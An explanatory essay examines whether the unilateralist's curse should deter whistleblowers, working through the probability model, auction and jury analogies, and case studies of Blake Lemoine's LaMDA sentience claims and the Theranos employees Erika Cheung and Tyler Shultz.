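# Does the unilateralist's curse apply to whistleblowers with private information?

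## What the unilateralist's curse says and what it assumes

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a group of well-meaning people to take an action too often when any one of them can take it alone, because the person with the highest estimate of its value decides for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, who named the curse, begin their 2016 paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, with a group of scientists who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are common knowledge. Nobody in the story is greedy, but any of the scientists could reveal the discovery alone, so one person's mistake was enough to make it public.

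Whistleblowing can look very much like this. A whistleblower is a member of an organisation who discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, without the organisation's consent. Definitions vary, but the one used by the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International includes hazardous activities alongside corrupt and illegal ones, according to the review *Whistleblowing in financial practice*, so a danger can qualify even if it breaks no law. The consent condition comes from Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*, which allows the recipient to be inside or outside the organisation but requires that the discloser be "not authorized to contact" them. An engineer who reports a fault to the safety office her company set up for that purpose is therefore not a whistleblower, but she becomes one if she takes the fault to a regulator against instructions.

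A whistleblower acts alone, on her own judgment, while colleagues who may know much the same have kept quiet. A friend or her employer's lawyer could therefore tell her that she is probably the one who has overestimated the value of speaking. Bostrom and his co-authors apply the curse to leaks. They mention the government documents that Wikileaks and Edward Snowden released, and observe that publication becomes more likely as more journalists get access to such material. Whether the advice to the whistleblower is good depends on the model's assumptions, and the model is short enough to work through by hand.

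### The model

Suppose each of N people could make the same disclosure alone. The disclosure has a true value for the common good, V\*, which is positive if someone should make it and negative if nobody should. No one knows V\*, but each person has an estimate equal to V\* plus an error d. The errors all follow the same distribution and are independent, meaning that one person's error gives no clue to anyone else's. F(d) is the probability that an error is d or lower. Each person discloses if her estimate is above zero and otherwise stays silent.

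Now suppose that V\* is negative, so that everyone ought to stay silent. One person gets this wrong if V\* + d is above zero, which is to say if her error is larger than −V\*. The chance of that is

p = 1 − F(−V\*).

She therefore stays silent, correctly, with probability F(−V\*). Because the errors are independent, the chance that all N people stay silent is F(−V\*) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one of them discloses is whatever remains:

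P = 1 − F(−V\*)^N.

For a worked case, let the errors be normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1, and let V\* = −1, so that the disclosure does harm about as large as a typical error. F(1) is 0.841. One person with the power to disclose will then do so wrongly about 16% of the time. With four people the figure is 1 − 0.841^4, or 50%, and with five it is 58%. (The 2016 paper has the curve passing 50% at four people. The exact value is 49.9%, which makes no difference to the argument.)

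| People able to disclose (N) | Chance that a harmful disclosure happens (V\* = −1) | Chance that a good disclosure never happens (V\* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 40% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 82% | under 0.001% |

People who invoke the curse tend to leave out the right-hand column, though it is as much a part of the model as the middle one. A good disclosure is lost only if everyone errs on the side of caution. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas 2013), an earlier draft with fuller endnotes, gives the expected payoff when each of N people acts on their own judgment as V\*(1 − F(−V\*)^N). For positive V\* this is close to V\*, so the paper focuses on negative values.

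The chance that somebody discloses depends heavily on how bad the disclosure would be. With five people, it is 84% at V\* = −0.5 and 11% at V\* = −2. The 2013 endnotes also contain a short proof that P approaches 1 as N grows, with one exception. If errors have an upper limit and the harm exceeds it, then F(−V\*) is 1 and nobody ever discloses, however many people there are. For example, nobody at a bank misjudges the value of publishing customers' passwords. The curse mainly matters in cases where decent people could disagree.

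The curse arises even if no one is biased. The errors are symmetric around zero, so each person is as likely to undervalue the disclosure as to overvalue it. Disclosure still happens too often because anyone may act alone, which means the most favourable estimate in the group decides the outcome.

### Auctions and juries

Economists found the same effect earlier, in auctions. Suppose five oil companies bid for a tract that is worth the same to all of them, and each company's estimate of that worth has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $10 million. The average of the five estimates will probably be close to the truth. But if each company bids its estimate, the one with the highest estimate wins the tract and overpays by about $11.6 million on average. This is called the winner's curse. Capen and colleagues reported it for mineral rights in 1971, and *Cursed yet Satisfied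 Agents* (2021) lists later findings for book publication rights and baseball's free-agent market. A sensible bidder therefore bids less than her estimate, offering what she calculates the tract would be worth if hers were the highest of the estimates.

The unilateralist's curse has the same structure as the winner's curse in auctions, except that the unilateralist wants what is good for everyone rather than a bargain for herself.

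Having private evidence about V\* does not by itself take a whistleblower out of the model, because everyone's estimate in the model is already private. In a standard example from the auction literature, people bid for a prize equal to all the money in all their wallets. Each bidder knows only what is in her own wallet, but the winner's curse still applies, because a bidder who wins has probably overestimated what is in the others. Having *better* evidence than the others could take a whistleblower out of the model, but the fact that they have not seen her evidence does not show that it is better, since she has not seen theirs either.

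By contrast, the French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority vote becomes more likely to be right as a group grows, provided that each member is right more than half the time and the members err independently. With V\* = −1, a majority of the five people above will wrongly favour disclosure about 3% of the time. If they average their estimates and disclose only when the average is positive, they will be wrong about 1% of the time. If any one of them may act alone, the same evidence leads to a harmful disclosure 58% of the time.

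Bostrom and his co-authors call the curse the obverse of Condorcet's theorem, and the comparison shows that the advice to hold back depends on a whistleblower's colleagues knowing something about the matter. If they do, their combined opinion is much better than hers, and she would do well to consult them if she could. But she seldom knows their opinions. She knows only that they have stayed silent, and their silence counts as a vote against disclosure only if they stayed silent because they think it would do harm. It doesn't count as one if they never saw the file or are afraid for their jobs.

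### Raising the threshold

A person's threshold is the level her estimate must exceed before she acts. The naive threshold is zero, but a group that understands its situation can protect itself by using a higher one. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best shared threshold, assuming that V\* is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1, that the noise in each estimate also has variance 1, and that everyone knows all of this and uses the same threshold. The best threshold is zero for one person, 0.54 for two and 1 for four.

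On this prior, a careful person halves her own estimate anyway, because extreme values of V\* are rare and a high estimate is partly luck. An estimate of 1 therefore means that, on her own evidence, she expects the disclosure to be worth 0.5. A threshold of 1 is demanding because it requires her to stay silent when she expects a benefit smaller than that.

With four people and V\* = −1, moving the threshold from zero to 1 cuts the chance of the harmful disclosure from 50% to 9%. But at V\* = +1, the same change raises the chance that nobody makes the good disclosure from under 0.1% to 6%. Every rule of this kind makes one mistake less likely and the other more likely. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), an economic study of how organisations approve projects, describes the same trade-off in committees of fixed size, where requiring wider agreement means approving fewer bad projects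 and rejecting more good ones.

The figures 0.54 and 1 assume that, before anyone looks at the evidence, a disclosure is as likely to be harmful as good, so it would be a mistake to apply them to a real workplace. The right threshold is lower in an industry where most of the disclosures people contemplate are good, and higher where most are bad. The 2013 draft acknowledges in an endnote that real agents will probably have different priors and overlapping information, and will not know how many others there are. It says the formula can accommodate all this, but only with a far more complex model. The direction of the adjustment is more likely to hold in practice than its size.

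Coarse evidence calls for a slightly different adjustment. Suppose each person sees only a red or a green light, and green is correct 75% of the time. People can't raise their threshold for acting, because red and green are the only signals. According to the 2013 endnotes, a group does better if each person who sees green acts only some of the time, with a probability that falls as the group grows, than if everyone who sees green acts. The group still has enough chances for somebody to act if the action is good.

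### The principle of conformity

The paper's general rule, the principle of conformity, applies to people who act out of concern for the common good when any one of them can take the action, or stop it, whatever the others do. Each person should become less ready to act alone, by as much as would be expected to remove the group's excess of action if everyone did the same. The principle doesn't specify how to achieve this, but the paper describes three ways.

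The obvious remedy is for the people concerned to share their data and reasoning. This will resolve many disagreements, and those that remain will at least rest on the same facts. It is often the best remedy, but a whistleblower often cannot use it. She may not know who else has seen the evidence, and talking may alert the people she suspects. If the dispute is about whether to release information, sharing that information to settle the dispute can amount to releasing it, as "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" points out.

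People who cannot talk to each other can still adjust their estimates, much as bidders shade their bids in an auction. Before acting, a person asks what the disclosure would be worth if her estimate were the most favourable of all, and acts only if the answer is still positive. The thresholds above are the exact version of this test. The authors doubt that many people could carry out the calculation, and note that value in real cases seldom comes as a single number.

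Under the last method, each person keeps her own opinion of the disclosure but lets the group, or someone it has designated, decide whether to make it. The slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought." Almost any rule works if it leaves the decision to a single judgment chosen without regard to its content. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives the playful example of a rule that only the tallest person may act, which would lower the chance that anyone in a group of five acts from 58% to 16%, the same as for one person alone. Its serious suggestions are to follow existing laws and customs where these restrain unilateral action, to hold a majority vote among those able to act, or, if no vote is possible, to imagine one and abide by the likely result.

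Deference is awkward for somebody inside an organisation because the nearest existing institution is usually her employer. The 2016 paper acknowledges that deferring to institutions can mean deferring to biased procedures or agents. It also gives Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, as a hard case for its own principle, since he would presumably have lost an imagined vote among his colleagues.

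### When any one person can block

The curse becomes one of inaction when an action needs everyone's cooperation, because any one person can stop it. The paper's example is from Norse mythology, where the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if every object in the world will weep for him, and one giantess refuses. A more familiar example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The same formula applies with the signs changed. If an action has V\* = +1 and each of five people can veto it, the chance that at least one of them wrongly does so is 58%.

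This version applies directly to reports that stay inside an organisation. An engineer's warning may have to pass five managers on its way to the board, each of whom forwards it only if he thinks it worth the board's time. Even if all five are honest and judge as well as the people in the earlier examples, a warning that ought to reach the board (V\* = +1) will fail to get there more often than not.

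The principle of conformity also applies here, but it favours disclosure. A manager who can block a report alone should do so only if his opinion of it is more than slightly negative. With four such managers and the same prior that gave a threshold of 1, each should forward every report he rates above −1. An employer who cites the curse against a whistleblower should be asked whether its own managers follow the same rule.

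### What a whistleblowing case may break

The result needs six things to be true at once, and a real case may lack any of them.

The model assumes that V\* is the same for everybody and does not depend on who acts. Two accountants may agree on every fact about a fraud but differ over how much the jobs of 3,000 innocent employees should count against the losses of investors. Neither has made the kind of error the model describes, and averaging their opinions will not bring them closer to a truth about the numbers. It can also matter who discloses, since a named engineer with documents may do good where an anonymous rumour would only do damage.

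The model assumes that everyone's evidence is equally good. Each person's error comes from the same distribution, so nobody has special reason to trust her own judgment. Whistleblowers do seem to understand what they report. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) drew 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers, and in at least 90% of them the whistleblower understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. But the assumption is about how whistleblowers' evidence compares with that of colleagues who stayed silent, and the figure doesn't measure how much those colleagues understood.

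Errors are unlikely to be independent in any workplace where people read the same memos and talk to each other, and shared errors weaken the curse. Li and Hai (2026) show in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* that as the correlation between members' errors approaches 1, a committee of fixed size behaves like a single member, whether it requires one vote, a majority or unanimity. If V\* = −1 and the errors of any two of five people have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a harmful disclosure is about 41%, compared with 58% when errors are independent.

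Shared errors also weaken the case for deferring to colleagues. At that same correlation, Li and Hai's formula implies that the majority in an infinitely large group would still be wrong about 8% of the time, whereas with independent errors it would be certain to be right. The formula applies to any group of voters, but their measurements come from the votes of 28 language models and don't show how similar the errors of one company's staff are.

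The curse also assumes that several people are able to act. N in the formula is the number who could make the disclosure *and* who would make it if their estimates came out positive. A thousand employees may have access to a folder that only three have opened, so N can be much smaller than the number with access. A larger number also does not always mean more disclosure. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) finds that when disclosing is costly, each person with something to disclose is less likely to do so if there are more such people. When concealing is costly, additional people have the opposite effect. The model concerns biased parties trying to sway a decision maker, so it applies to altruists only by analogy.

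The model also assumes that everyone cares only about the common good. For whistleblowers, this may be less naive than it sounds. Beri and Baker found apparent moral motives in at least 87% of their cases and financial incentives in 27%, with some people having both. Their sample leans towards famous cases and includes only people whose reports succeeded, so the 87% calls for caution, but they cite an earlier study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers that also found integrity and altruism among the main motives.

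Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, notes that employers often demote, bully or fire whistleblowers, and that some whistleblowers go to prison. Between 57% and 67% of those in Beri and Baker's sample suffered retaliation. A person who expects retaliation will want much more than a slightly positive estimate before she speaks. Suppose that fear leads each of five people to wait for an estimate above 2. A harmful disclosure with V\* = −1 now happens less than 1% of the time, but a good one with V\* = +1 fails to happen 42% of the time. Fear has moved the group from too many disclosures to too few, without changing how well its members judge the facts.

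Finally, the argument assumes that a single act settles the matter. The HIV scientist cannot take back what he said at the conference, but much whistleblowing is slower and easier to correct. In half of Beri and Baker's cases the first report went to someone inside the organisation, while over 80% of last reports went to someone outside, so the typical whistleblower moved towards more independent listeners. A report to a regulator usually opens an inquiry, which may find nothing. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" argues that the curse persists in a milder form for reversible actions, since people waste effort on undoing them and some harm may come before anyone notices. That seems right, so the calculation has to separate kinds of disclosure, because a confidential report and a leak to a newspaper have different values of V\* even when the evidence is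 identical.

### The group's record and one person's choice

People who cite the curse often conflate two questions. The first is whether disclosures happen too often across all the occasions on which several people could disclose something. The second is whether a particular person would do good by disclosing the particular file she has.

The threshold calculation assumed that good and harmful disclosures are equally common among possible disclosures. On the same assumption, if only one person could disclose, and she acted on any positive estimate, 25% of actual disclosures would be harmful. With five such people, the share rises to 40%. An official who sets policy for a whole government department has good reason to care about that difference.

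The 40% chance of doing harm is an average over disclosers whose estimates were just above the threshold and those whose estimates were far above it, so it would be wrong for each discloser to take it as her own chance. On the same prior, and going only by her own evidence, someone whose estimate is 0.2 has a 44% chance of being wrong that the disclosure does good, while someone whose estimate is 2 has an 8% chance. Other people's silence may be a reason to raise these figures, lower them or leave them unchanged, depending on why they are silent.

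*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online reply to the 2016 paper, points out that the frequency result holds for people who act naively on their own impressions. A rational altruist would reason as if her choice were decisive, meaning that nobody else will disclose. If everyone reasoned this way, the probability of error would no longer approach certainty as the group grew. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* had already made much the same point about rational agents in discussing how to lift the curse. So P = 1 − F(−V\*)^N describes how a group of naive people behaves, not what any member of the group should believe.

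Whether a group discloses too much or too little overall does not settle whether a particular member should disclose. Bostrom and colleagues accept that where other forces already hold people back, the curse may bring the amount of unilateral action closer to what it should be, and that their principle is decisive only where the curse outweighs those forces. There may be far too few disclosures from a hospital where nearly everybody is afraid to speak, but a nurse there may still have misread the chart she is about to send to the newspaper. In a ministry that leaks every week, the only official who holds the original of a forged document may still have strong reason to disclose it.

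## Google's LaMDA, 2022: colleagues with the same evidence disagreed

In June 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, believed one of the company's chatbots had become sentient. Hundreds of his colleagues had used the same chatbot, and Google said it knew of nobody else who had made such claims. Few disclosures fit the model of the unilateralist's curse so well, so the case is useful for working out how much a person should infer from her colleagues' silence.

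### How Lemoine came to publish

LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) was Google's system for building chatbots. It ran on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. Tiku (2022) reported in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* that Lemoine worked in Google's Responsible AI organisation and began talking to LaMDA in autumn 2021, after he signed up to test whether it used discriminatory or hateful language. When he asked it about religion, it produced text about its own rights and personhood, and he decided to press further.

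Lemoine is also a Christian mystic priest, and he told Tiku that he had concluded as a priest that LaMDA was a person, then tried to prove it by experiment. He emphasized his doubts more in a later interview with Ruggiero (2023), in *How Do We Meet the AI Moment?*, where he said he knew he might be seeing what he wanted to see, so he spent months trying to prove himself wrong. He looked for signs that LaMDA was playacting when it talked about emotions, that it had no cohesive personality and that it did no complex reasoning, but none of these tests changed his mind.

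He took the matter to his employer first. He told NPR that a vice president laughed at him (*The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'*, 2022). In a blog post quoted by BigDATAwire (2022), he said he then ran more experiments with advice from outsiders, including Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team. In April 2022 he sent top executives a document titled "Is LaMDA Sentient?" It was more cautious than the headlines that followed. He wrote that "we can't answer that question definitively at this point" but should take it seriously (Popular Science, *Unpacking Google's 'sentient' AI controversy*).

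Vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Jen Gennai, the head of Responsible Innovation, looked into Lemoine's claims that LaMDA was sentient and dismissed them. Google's spokesman said that ethicists and technologists had reviewed the evidence, and that the company had told Lemoine there was "lots of evidence against it". Lemoine then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and talked to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered Google's unethical activities. On 6 June Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. Just before he lost access to his account, he wrote to an internal mailing list of 200 people under the subject line "LaMDA is sentient". Tiku reported that nobody replied.

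The *Post*'s article appeared on 11 June, and Lemoine published a transcript of his conversations. On 22 July Google announced that it had fired him and called his claims "wholly unfounded" (Cabral, 2022, *Google fires software engineer Blake Lemoine*). When the technology site Futurism later interviewed him, he had not changed his mind.

### How well the model fits

Lemoine's evidence was what LaMDA typed to him, and his colleagues could converse with it too. He told NPR that he had never had access to the parts of the system that would show what was happening inside it when it claimed to meditate. Google said, in a statement reported in Metz's *No, Google's AI is not sentient*, that "hundreds of researchers and engineers" had conversed with LaMDA and that the company knew of no one else making such wide-ranging assertions. It also said LaMDA had been through 11 reviews under its AI principles.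 Google had an obvious interest in making Lemoine look isolated, but the outside researchers whose reactions Metz collected generally agreed that LaMDA was nowhere near conscious.

Any of those hundreds could have called a reporter, so N was large. Lemoine doesn't seem to have been acting for gain. Mitchell used to introduce him to newcomers as "Google's conscience". Yet when she read a shortened version of his document, she saw a computer program and not a person. Both had a record of caring about the ethics of AI, and one had advised the other, but they interpreted much the same text in opposite ways.

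Opinion at Google also varied, as in the model, with Lemoine at the far end. He had a collaborator in his interviews with LaMDA. In a post that Dazed quoted, Lemoine wrote that "only a handful of people at Google" treated LaMDA as something whose consent might matter, which implies that a few did. Even Agüera y Arcas, who rejected the claim of sentience, had written in the *Economist* that he increasingly felt like he "was talking to something intelligent".

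The fit is imperfect, though, partly because LaMDA's replies depended on what people typed, so people using the same chat window could see different evidence. When Tiku asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it replied that it thought of itself as an AI-powered dialog agent. Lemoine said this was because she had treated it like a robot. Once she followed his advice on how to phrase her messages, the conversation went smoothly.

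Lemoine had hundreds of conversations that his colleagues had not seen, but he had shaped them himself. He told Ruggiero that he did not ask leading questions. Yet in the transcript, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, he tells LaMDA he assumes it would like more people at Google "to know that you're sentient", and asks whether that is true. A program that imitates human conversation would probably say yes to such a question whether or not it had any inner life. He and his collaborator also edited and rearranged the conversations to make them "enjoyable to read", according to the headline of Business Insider's *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient*. His extra conversations therefore gave him little evidence that his colleagues lacked.

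The dispute was partly about what would count as sentience. Lemoine argued that no scientific evidence could settle the matter "because no accepted scientific definition of 'sentience' exists", a point that Theos' *Is there anybody in there?* (2022) treats as important. Like the accountants who agree on the facts of a fraud but weigh jobs and losses differently, two engineers could agree on everything a transcript contains and still disagree about whether a transcript could ever show sentience.

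V\*, the true value of the disclosure, is also different from the truth of the claim disclosed. Lemoine told the *Post* that people have a right to shape technology that might significantly affect their lives, and that Google perhaps should not make all the choices. Publishing could have been worthwhile on those grounds even if LaMDA felt nothing. But Timnit Gebru, who had co-led the Ethical AI team with Mitchell, argued that the controversy drew attention away from harms that AI systems were already causing. Being sure that LaMDA was not sentient therefore did not quite settle whether to publish. Most of what Lemoine hoped to achieve still depended on his being right about LaMDA, or at least on a serious chance that he was, so his colleagues' disbelief counted against disclosure.

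### How much a colleague's silence should count

Bayes' rule gives the general answer, and it is easiest to state in odds. The odds that a disclosure would be good are the probability that it would be good divided by the probability that it would be bad, so a confidence of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. The likelihood ratio of silence is how probable a colleague's silence is if disclosure would be good, divided by how probable it is if disclosure would be bad. Call this ratio L₁ for the first colleague, L₂ for the second and so on. If the colleagues' errors are independent, then

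odds given that all are silent = her own odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × L₍N−1₎.

A ratio of 1 means a colleague's silence is no evidence either way. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more that silence counts against disclosure.

Suppose five people have evidence about a disclosure that, before anyone looks at the evidence, is as likely to be good as bad. Each person's evidence is correct 75% of the time, and anyone whose evidence is favourable discloses. A colleague therefore stays silent 25% of the time if the disclosure would be good, because her evidence misleads her, and 75% of the time if it would be bad. The likelihood ratio of her silence is 25/75, or one third.

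The fifth person has favourable evidence, so her own odds are 3 to 1. One colleague's silence makes them even, because that colleague must have seen unfavourable evidence of the same quality, which cancels out hers. Her confidence falls to 25% after a second silence, 10% after a third, and 3.6% after a fourth, which is odds of 1 to 27. She should then disclose only if missing a good disclosure would be more than 27 times as bad as making a harmful one.

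She should reason like this even if she cannot see what the others are doing. If one of them is going to disclose anyway, her choice changes nothing. Her choice matters only if none of them discloses, so she should ask what would be best in that case, when all four of the others have unfavourable evidence.

Hundreds of people used LaMDA, and the silence of many colleagues can be strong evidence even if each one's silence is weak evidence. Suppose that 300 colleagues had each formed an opinion with a 75% chance of being right, and that only one in fifty of those who agreed with Lemoine would have said so publicly. The likelihood ratio of each silence is then 0.985/0.995, or about 0.99, which barely changes the odds that Lemoine was right. But 300 silences together multiply those odds by 0.99^300, or about 0.05. Someone in Lemoine's position who began 75% confident should have ended about 13%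 confident.

That figure depends on the 300 people having erred independently, and they surely did not. Many had similar training, and many would have dismissed the idea for the same reason, that a language model only predicts text. If that reason was wrong, everyone who relied on it was wrong together, so 300 silences might be no stronger evidence than two or three independent ones. The lack of replies to the mailing list message is even weaker evidence, because the sender mentioned that he would soon be away, and most people would not answer such an email whatever they thought of LaMDA.

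Lemoine had his own reason to discount the company's verdict. In a post that AI and Faith quoted, he wrote that his boss did not believe computer programs could be people and was never going to change her mind. "That's not science," he wrote. "That's faith." This reasoning is sound, because a no from somebody who would say no whatever the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can be ignored. But it is hard to extend this to everyone who disagreed with him. Agüera y Arcas had just told the readers of the *Economist* how impressive he found LaMDA, and Mitchell thought highly of Lemoine, though she was not neutral when she came to his document, since she had warned in print about people seeing minds in language models. One would expect people like these to be the most open to persuasion, so their rejections should have lowered his confidence more than the silence of hundreds of strangers.

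### What happens if everyone reasons this way

The 3.6% figure holds only if the other four naively act on their own evidence. If they reason as carefully as the fifth person does, any of them who sees favourable evidence will also conclude that the rest must have seen unfavourable evidence, and will stay silent. But then everybody is silent whatever they have seen, so silence is no longer evidence of anything. Each person with favourable evidence is back to 75% confidence and should disclose. If they all act on that, silence becomes informative again, and the same reasoning leads back to staying silent.

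*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* resolves the circle with a result that Feddersen and Pesendorfer published in 1998 about juries. The stable outcome, if everyone follows the same rule, is for a person with favourable evidence to disclose only some of the time. Call that probability s. A colleague then stays silent with probability 1 − 0.75s if the disclosure would be good, and 1 − 0.25s if it would be bad. Nobody would choose at random unless disclosing and staying silent looked equally good to her. When a harmful disclosure and a missed good one are equally costly, that requires even odds in the case where she is decisive:

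3 × [(1 − 0.75s) / (1 − 0.25s)]^(N−1) = 1.

For a group of 15, the solution is s = 0.15, so someone with favourable evidence discloses about 15% of the time. For a group of five, the figure is 43%. In the group of 15, each silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.92, compared with 0.33 if the colleagues were naive. A member of that group who sees that nobody has disclosed should be undecided, rather than almost certain that disclosure would do harm.

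People don't decide at random whether to expose their employers, but the strength of their evidence varies, and a higher threshold for disclosure has much the same effect as randomizing, since only those with strongly favourable evidence then disclose. The result also broadly agrees with the advice that Bostrom and his co-authors gave for red and green lights, although they asked what would be best for the group, and here the same kind of rule follows from what each person would choose for herself.

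The table compares the three ways of deciding, with evidence that is 75% accurate and equal stakes.

| Group and rule | Harmful disclosure happens | Good disclosure never happens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 people, each acts on her own evidence | 76% | 0.1% |
| 5 people, each reasons as if decisive | 43% | 14% |
| 5 people, majority vote | 10% | 10% |
| 15 people, each acts on her own evidence | 99% | under 0.001% |
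| 15 people, each reasons as if decisive | 43% | 18% |
| 15 people, majority vote | 2% | 2% |

As the group grows without limit, if members each reason as if their own choice were decisive, the chance of a harmful disclosure approaches 1 − (1/3)^0.5, or about 42%, and the chance of missing a good one approaches (1/3)^1.5, or about 19%. The 42% is well short of certainty but still high. If good and harmful disclosures are equally common, five careful people who cannot talk to each other reach the wrong outcome about 29% of the time, compared with 25% for one person deciding alone. Careful reasoning offsets some of the damage caused by isolation, but a vote among the same people does far better.

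*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that the chance of a harmful disclosure in a large group can be close to zero or close to one, depending in part on the stakes and the quality of the evidence. The reply therefore shows that a whistleblower cannot tell how much her colleagues' silence means until she knows how they decide, but not that she may ignore it.

### Whether people reason as if decisive

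Juries that must be unanimous to convict offer a way to test this because they have the structure of the curse. Any one juror can prevent a conviction, just as any one employee can disclose. If a juror's evidence suggests innocence, her vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict, in which case they have probably seen evidence of guilt. She should therefore sometimes vote to convict against her own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's reasoning implies that, if each juror's evidence is 75% accurate, she should do so about 30% of the time in a jury of three and 64% in a jury of six.

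Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, gave each member of a group of three or six people private information about which of two states was true. The group then voted between decisions that stood for conviction and acquittal. They varied group size, whether conviction required a majority or a unanimous vote, and whether subjects could deliberate first. When conviction had to be unanimous, a large fraction of subjects voted to convict even though their own information pointed to innocence. This is roughly what the theory predicts, and it is hard to explain if people follow only their own evidence.

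The groups as a whole did not behave as predicted. Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted that juries would convict more innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, but Guarnaschelli and colleagues found that they convicted fewer. Convicting an innocent defendant corresponds to missing a good disclosure. In the table's groups of five, people who reason as if decisive miss more good disclosures than a majority vote does (14% against 10%), while naive people miss far fewer. Like the naive groups, the experimental juries made this error less often under unanimity than under majority rule. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could account for both findings by assuming that people make mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. When one vote is enough to acquit, one juror's mistake can decide the outcome.

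Later experiments had similar results. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* used larger juries and found that people vote strategically, but generally less than the theory predicts. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, did not tell subjects how accurate the private information was, and the subjects still voted strategically. This result is relevant to whistleblowers, who also aren't given a figure such as 75% for the accuracy of their information.

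Auction bidders seem to do worse than jurors, at least until they have a lot of practice. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) reviews experiments in which the winner's curse persisted despite high stakes and moderate experience, and faded only among very experienced bidders. In one experiment, managers from construction firms, who bid for contracts at work, did no better than students. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a study of federal auctions in which firms bid very rationally, but those firms were bidding in their own line of business.

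Cohen and Li's theory describes players who can predict what others will do but fail to draw conclusions from it. In their example, conditions are good with probability 3/4. One player can see the conditions and takes part only if they are good. A second player cannot see them and must decide whether to enter. She gains 1 if she enters and the first player takes part. If she enters without him, she loses 1 in good conditions and 5 in bad ones. Because he stays out only when conditions are bad, entering is worth 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 5 = −1/2 to her, and she should stay out. A player who neglects this connection knows that he will be absent a quarter of the time, but treats his absence as unrelated to the conditions. She values entering without him at −2, the average over good and bad conditions, and entering overall at 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 2 = +1/4. She therefore enters and loses 1/2 on average.

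Earlier theories of this mistake assumed that players had somehow learned exactly how often others act. Cohen and Li drop that assumption and still find the mistake. Their theory therefore fits whistleblowers better, since most of them face the decision once and have no earlier attempts to learn from. Cohen and Li also cite a 2025 experiment in which each person bid against computer players that copied that person's past bids. The results count against the idea that bidders go wrong because they hold false beliefs about how others behave, and the mistake seems to lie in what they infer from that behavior.

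A whistleblower has an advantage over these bidders because she can often observe whether her colleagues stay silent. Lemoine could see that nobody had answered his email, and his superiors had told him that they disagreed. He accounted for this by telling Ruggiero that Turing had underestimated people's ability "to rationalize and deny the evidence of their own senses", which would explain why so many colleagues could look at LaMDA and still be wrong. Anyone could use that explanation to defend any belief against any number of dissenters. Lemoine would have had a better reason to discount his colleagues if they had never seen what he saw, but they could open the same chat window.

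## Theranos, 2014–2016: evidence that most colleagues did not have

Theranos was a Californian company that claimed it could run accurate blood tests on a drop of blood from a fingertip. By early 2014 two young employees, Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, had concluded that its tests were unreliable, and later evidence supports them. Like Lemoine, they disagreed with an employer whose senior staff were far better qualified. But only a small group at Theranos watched the tests fail, while hundreds of people at Google had talked to LaMDA.

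Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and ran it with Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, its president. In September 2013 Theranos began testing customers of the pharmacy chain Walgreens. It ran some tests on its own small machine, the Edison, which never handled more than 12 types of test, and the rest on other manufacturers' equipment. Holmes and Balwani hid the use of that equipment from investors.

### What Cheung and Shultz saw, and who else could see it

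Theranos hired Cheung straight from college, and she worked there from October 2013 until April 2014. Before running patients' samples on an Edison, she had to run a quality control by giving the machine a sample of known concentration and checking whether its result fell within an acceptable range. The Ninth Circuit's *Appendix* (2026), which contains the appeal opinion in the fraud case against Holmes and Balwani, records her testimony that for every test, about one check in four failed, even when staff changed the device.

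Employees sometimes donated blood for testing, and when she did, the Edison always showed a vitamin D deficiency that conventional machines did not find. In November 2013, a month after she joined, she tried to alert colleagues to failed vitamin D controls, according to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial*. BNN Bloomberg's *Theranos whistle blower tells of being star struck by Holmes* reported that she also kept spreadsheets of the problems she found.

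When a control failed, staff could delete one or two data points so that it passed. In testimony quoted in KTVU's *Elizabeth Holmes Trial*, Cheung called this "cherry-picking" and said there were "no rules" for it. The deletions affected what patients received, and they also meant that a manager who read only the final result would see a pass, while someone who ran the control would know it had failed at first.

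Shultz, whose grandfather sat on the company's board, took similar concerns to Holmes, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023). Several people senior to Shultz and Cheung had seen much the same problems. Some scientists had resigned before the Walgreens launch because they thought the machines were too unreliable to use on patients. Adam Rosendorff, a laboratory director, raised his concerns with Holmes and Balwani and resigned in November 2014, saying he felt pressured to vouch for results he did not trust. Mark Pandori, another laboratory director during Cheung's time there, testified that the Edison failed quality control notably more often than other equipment he knew.

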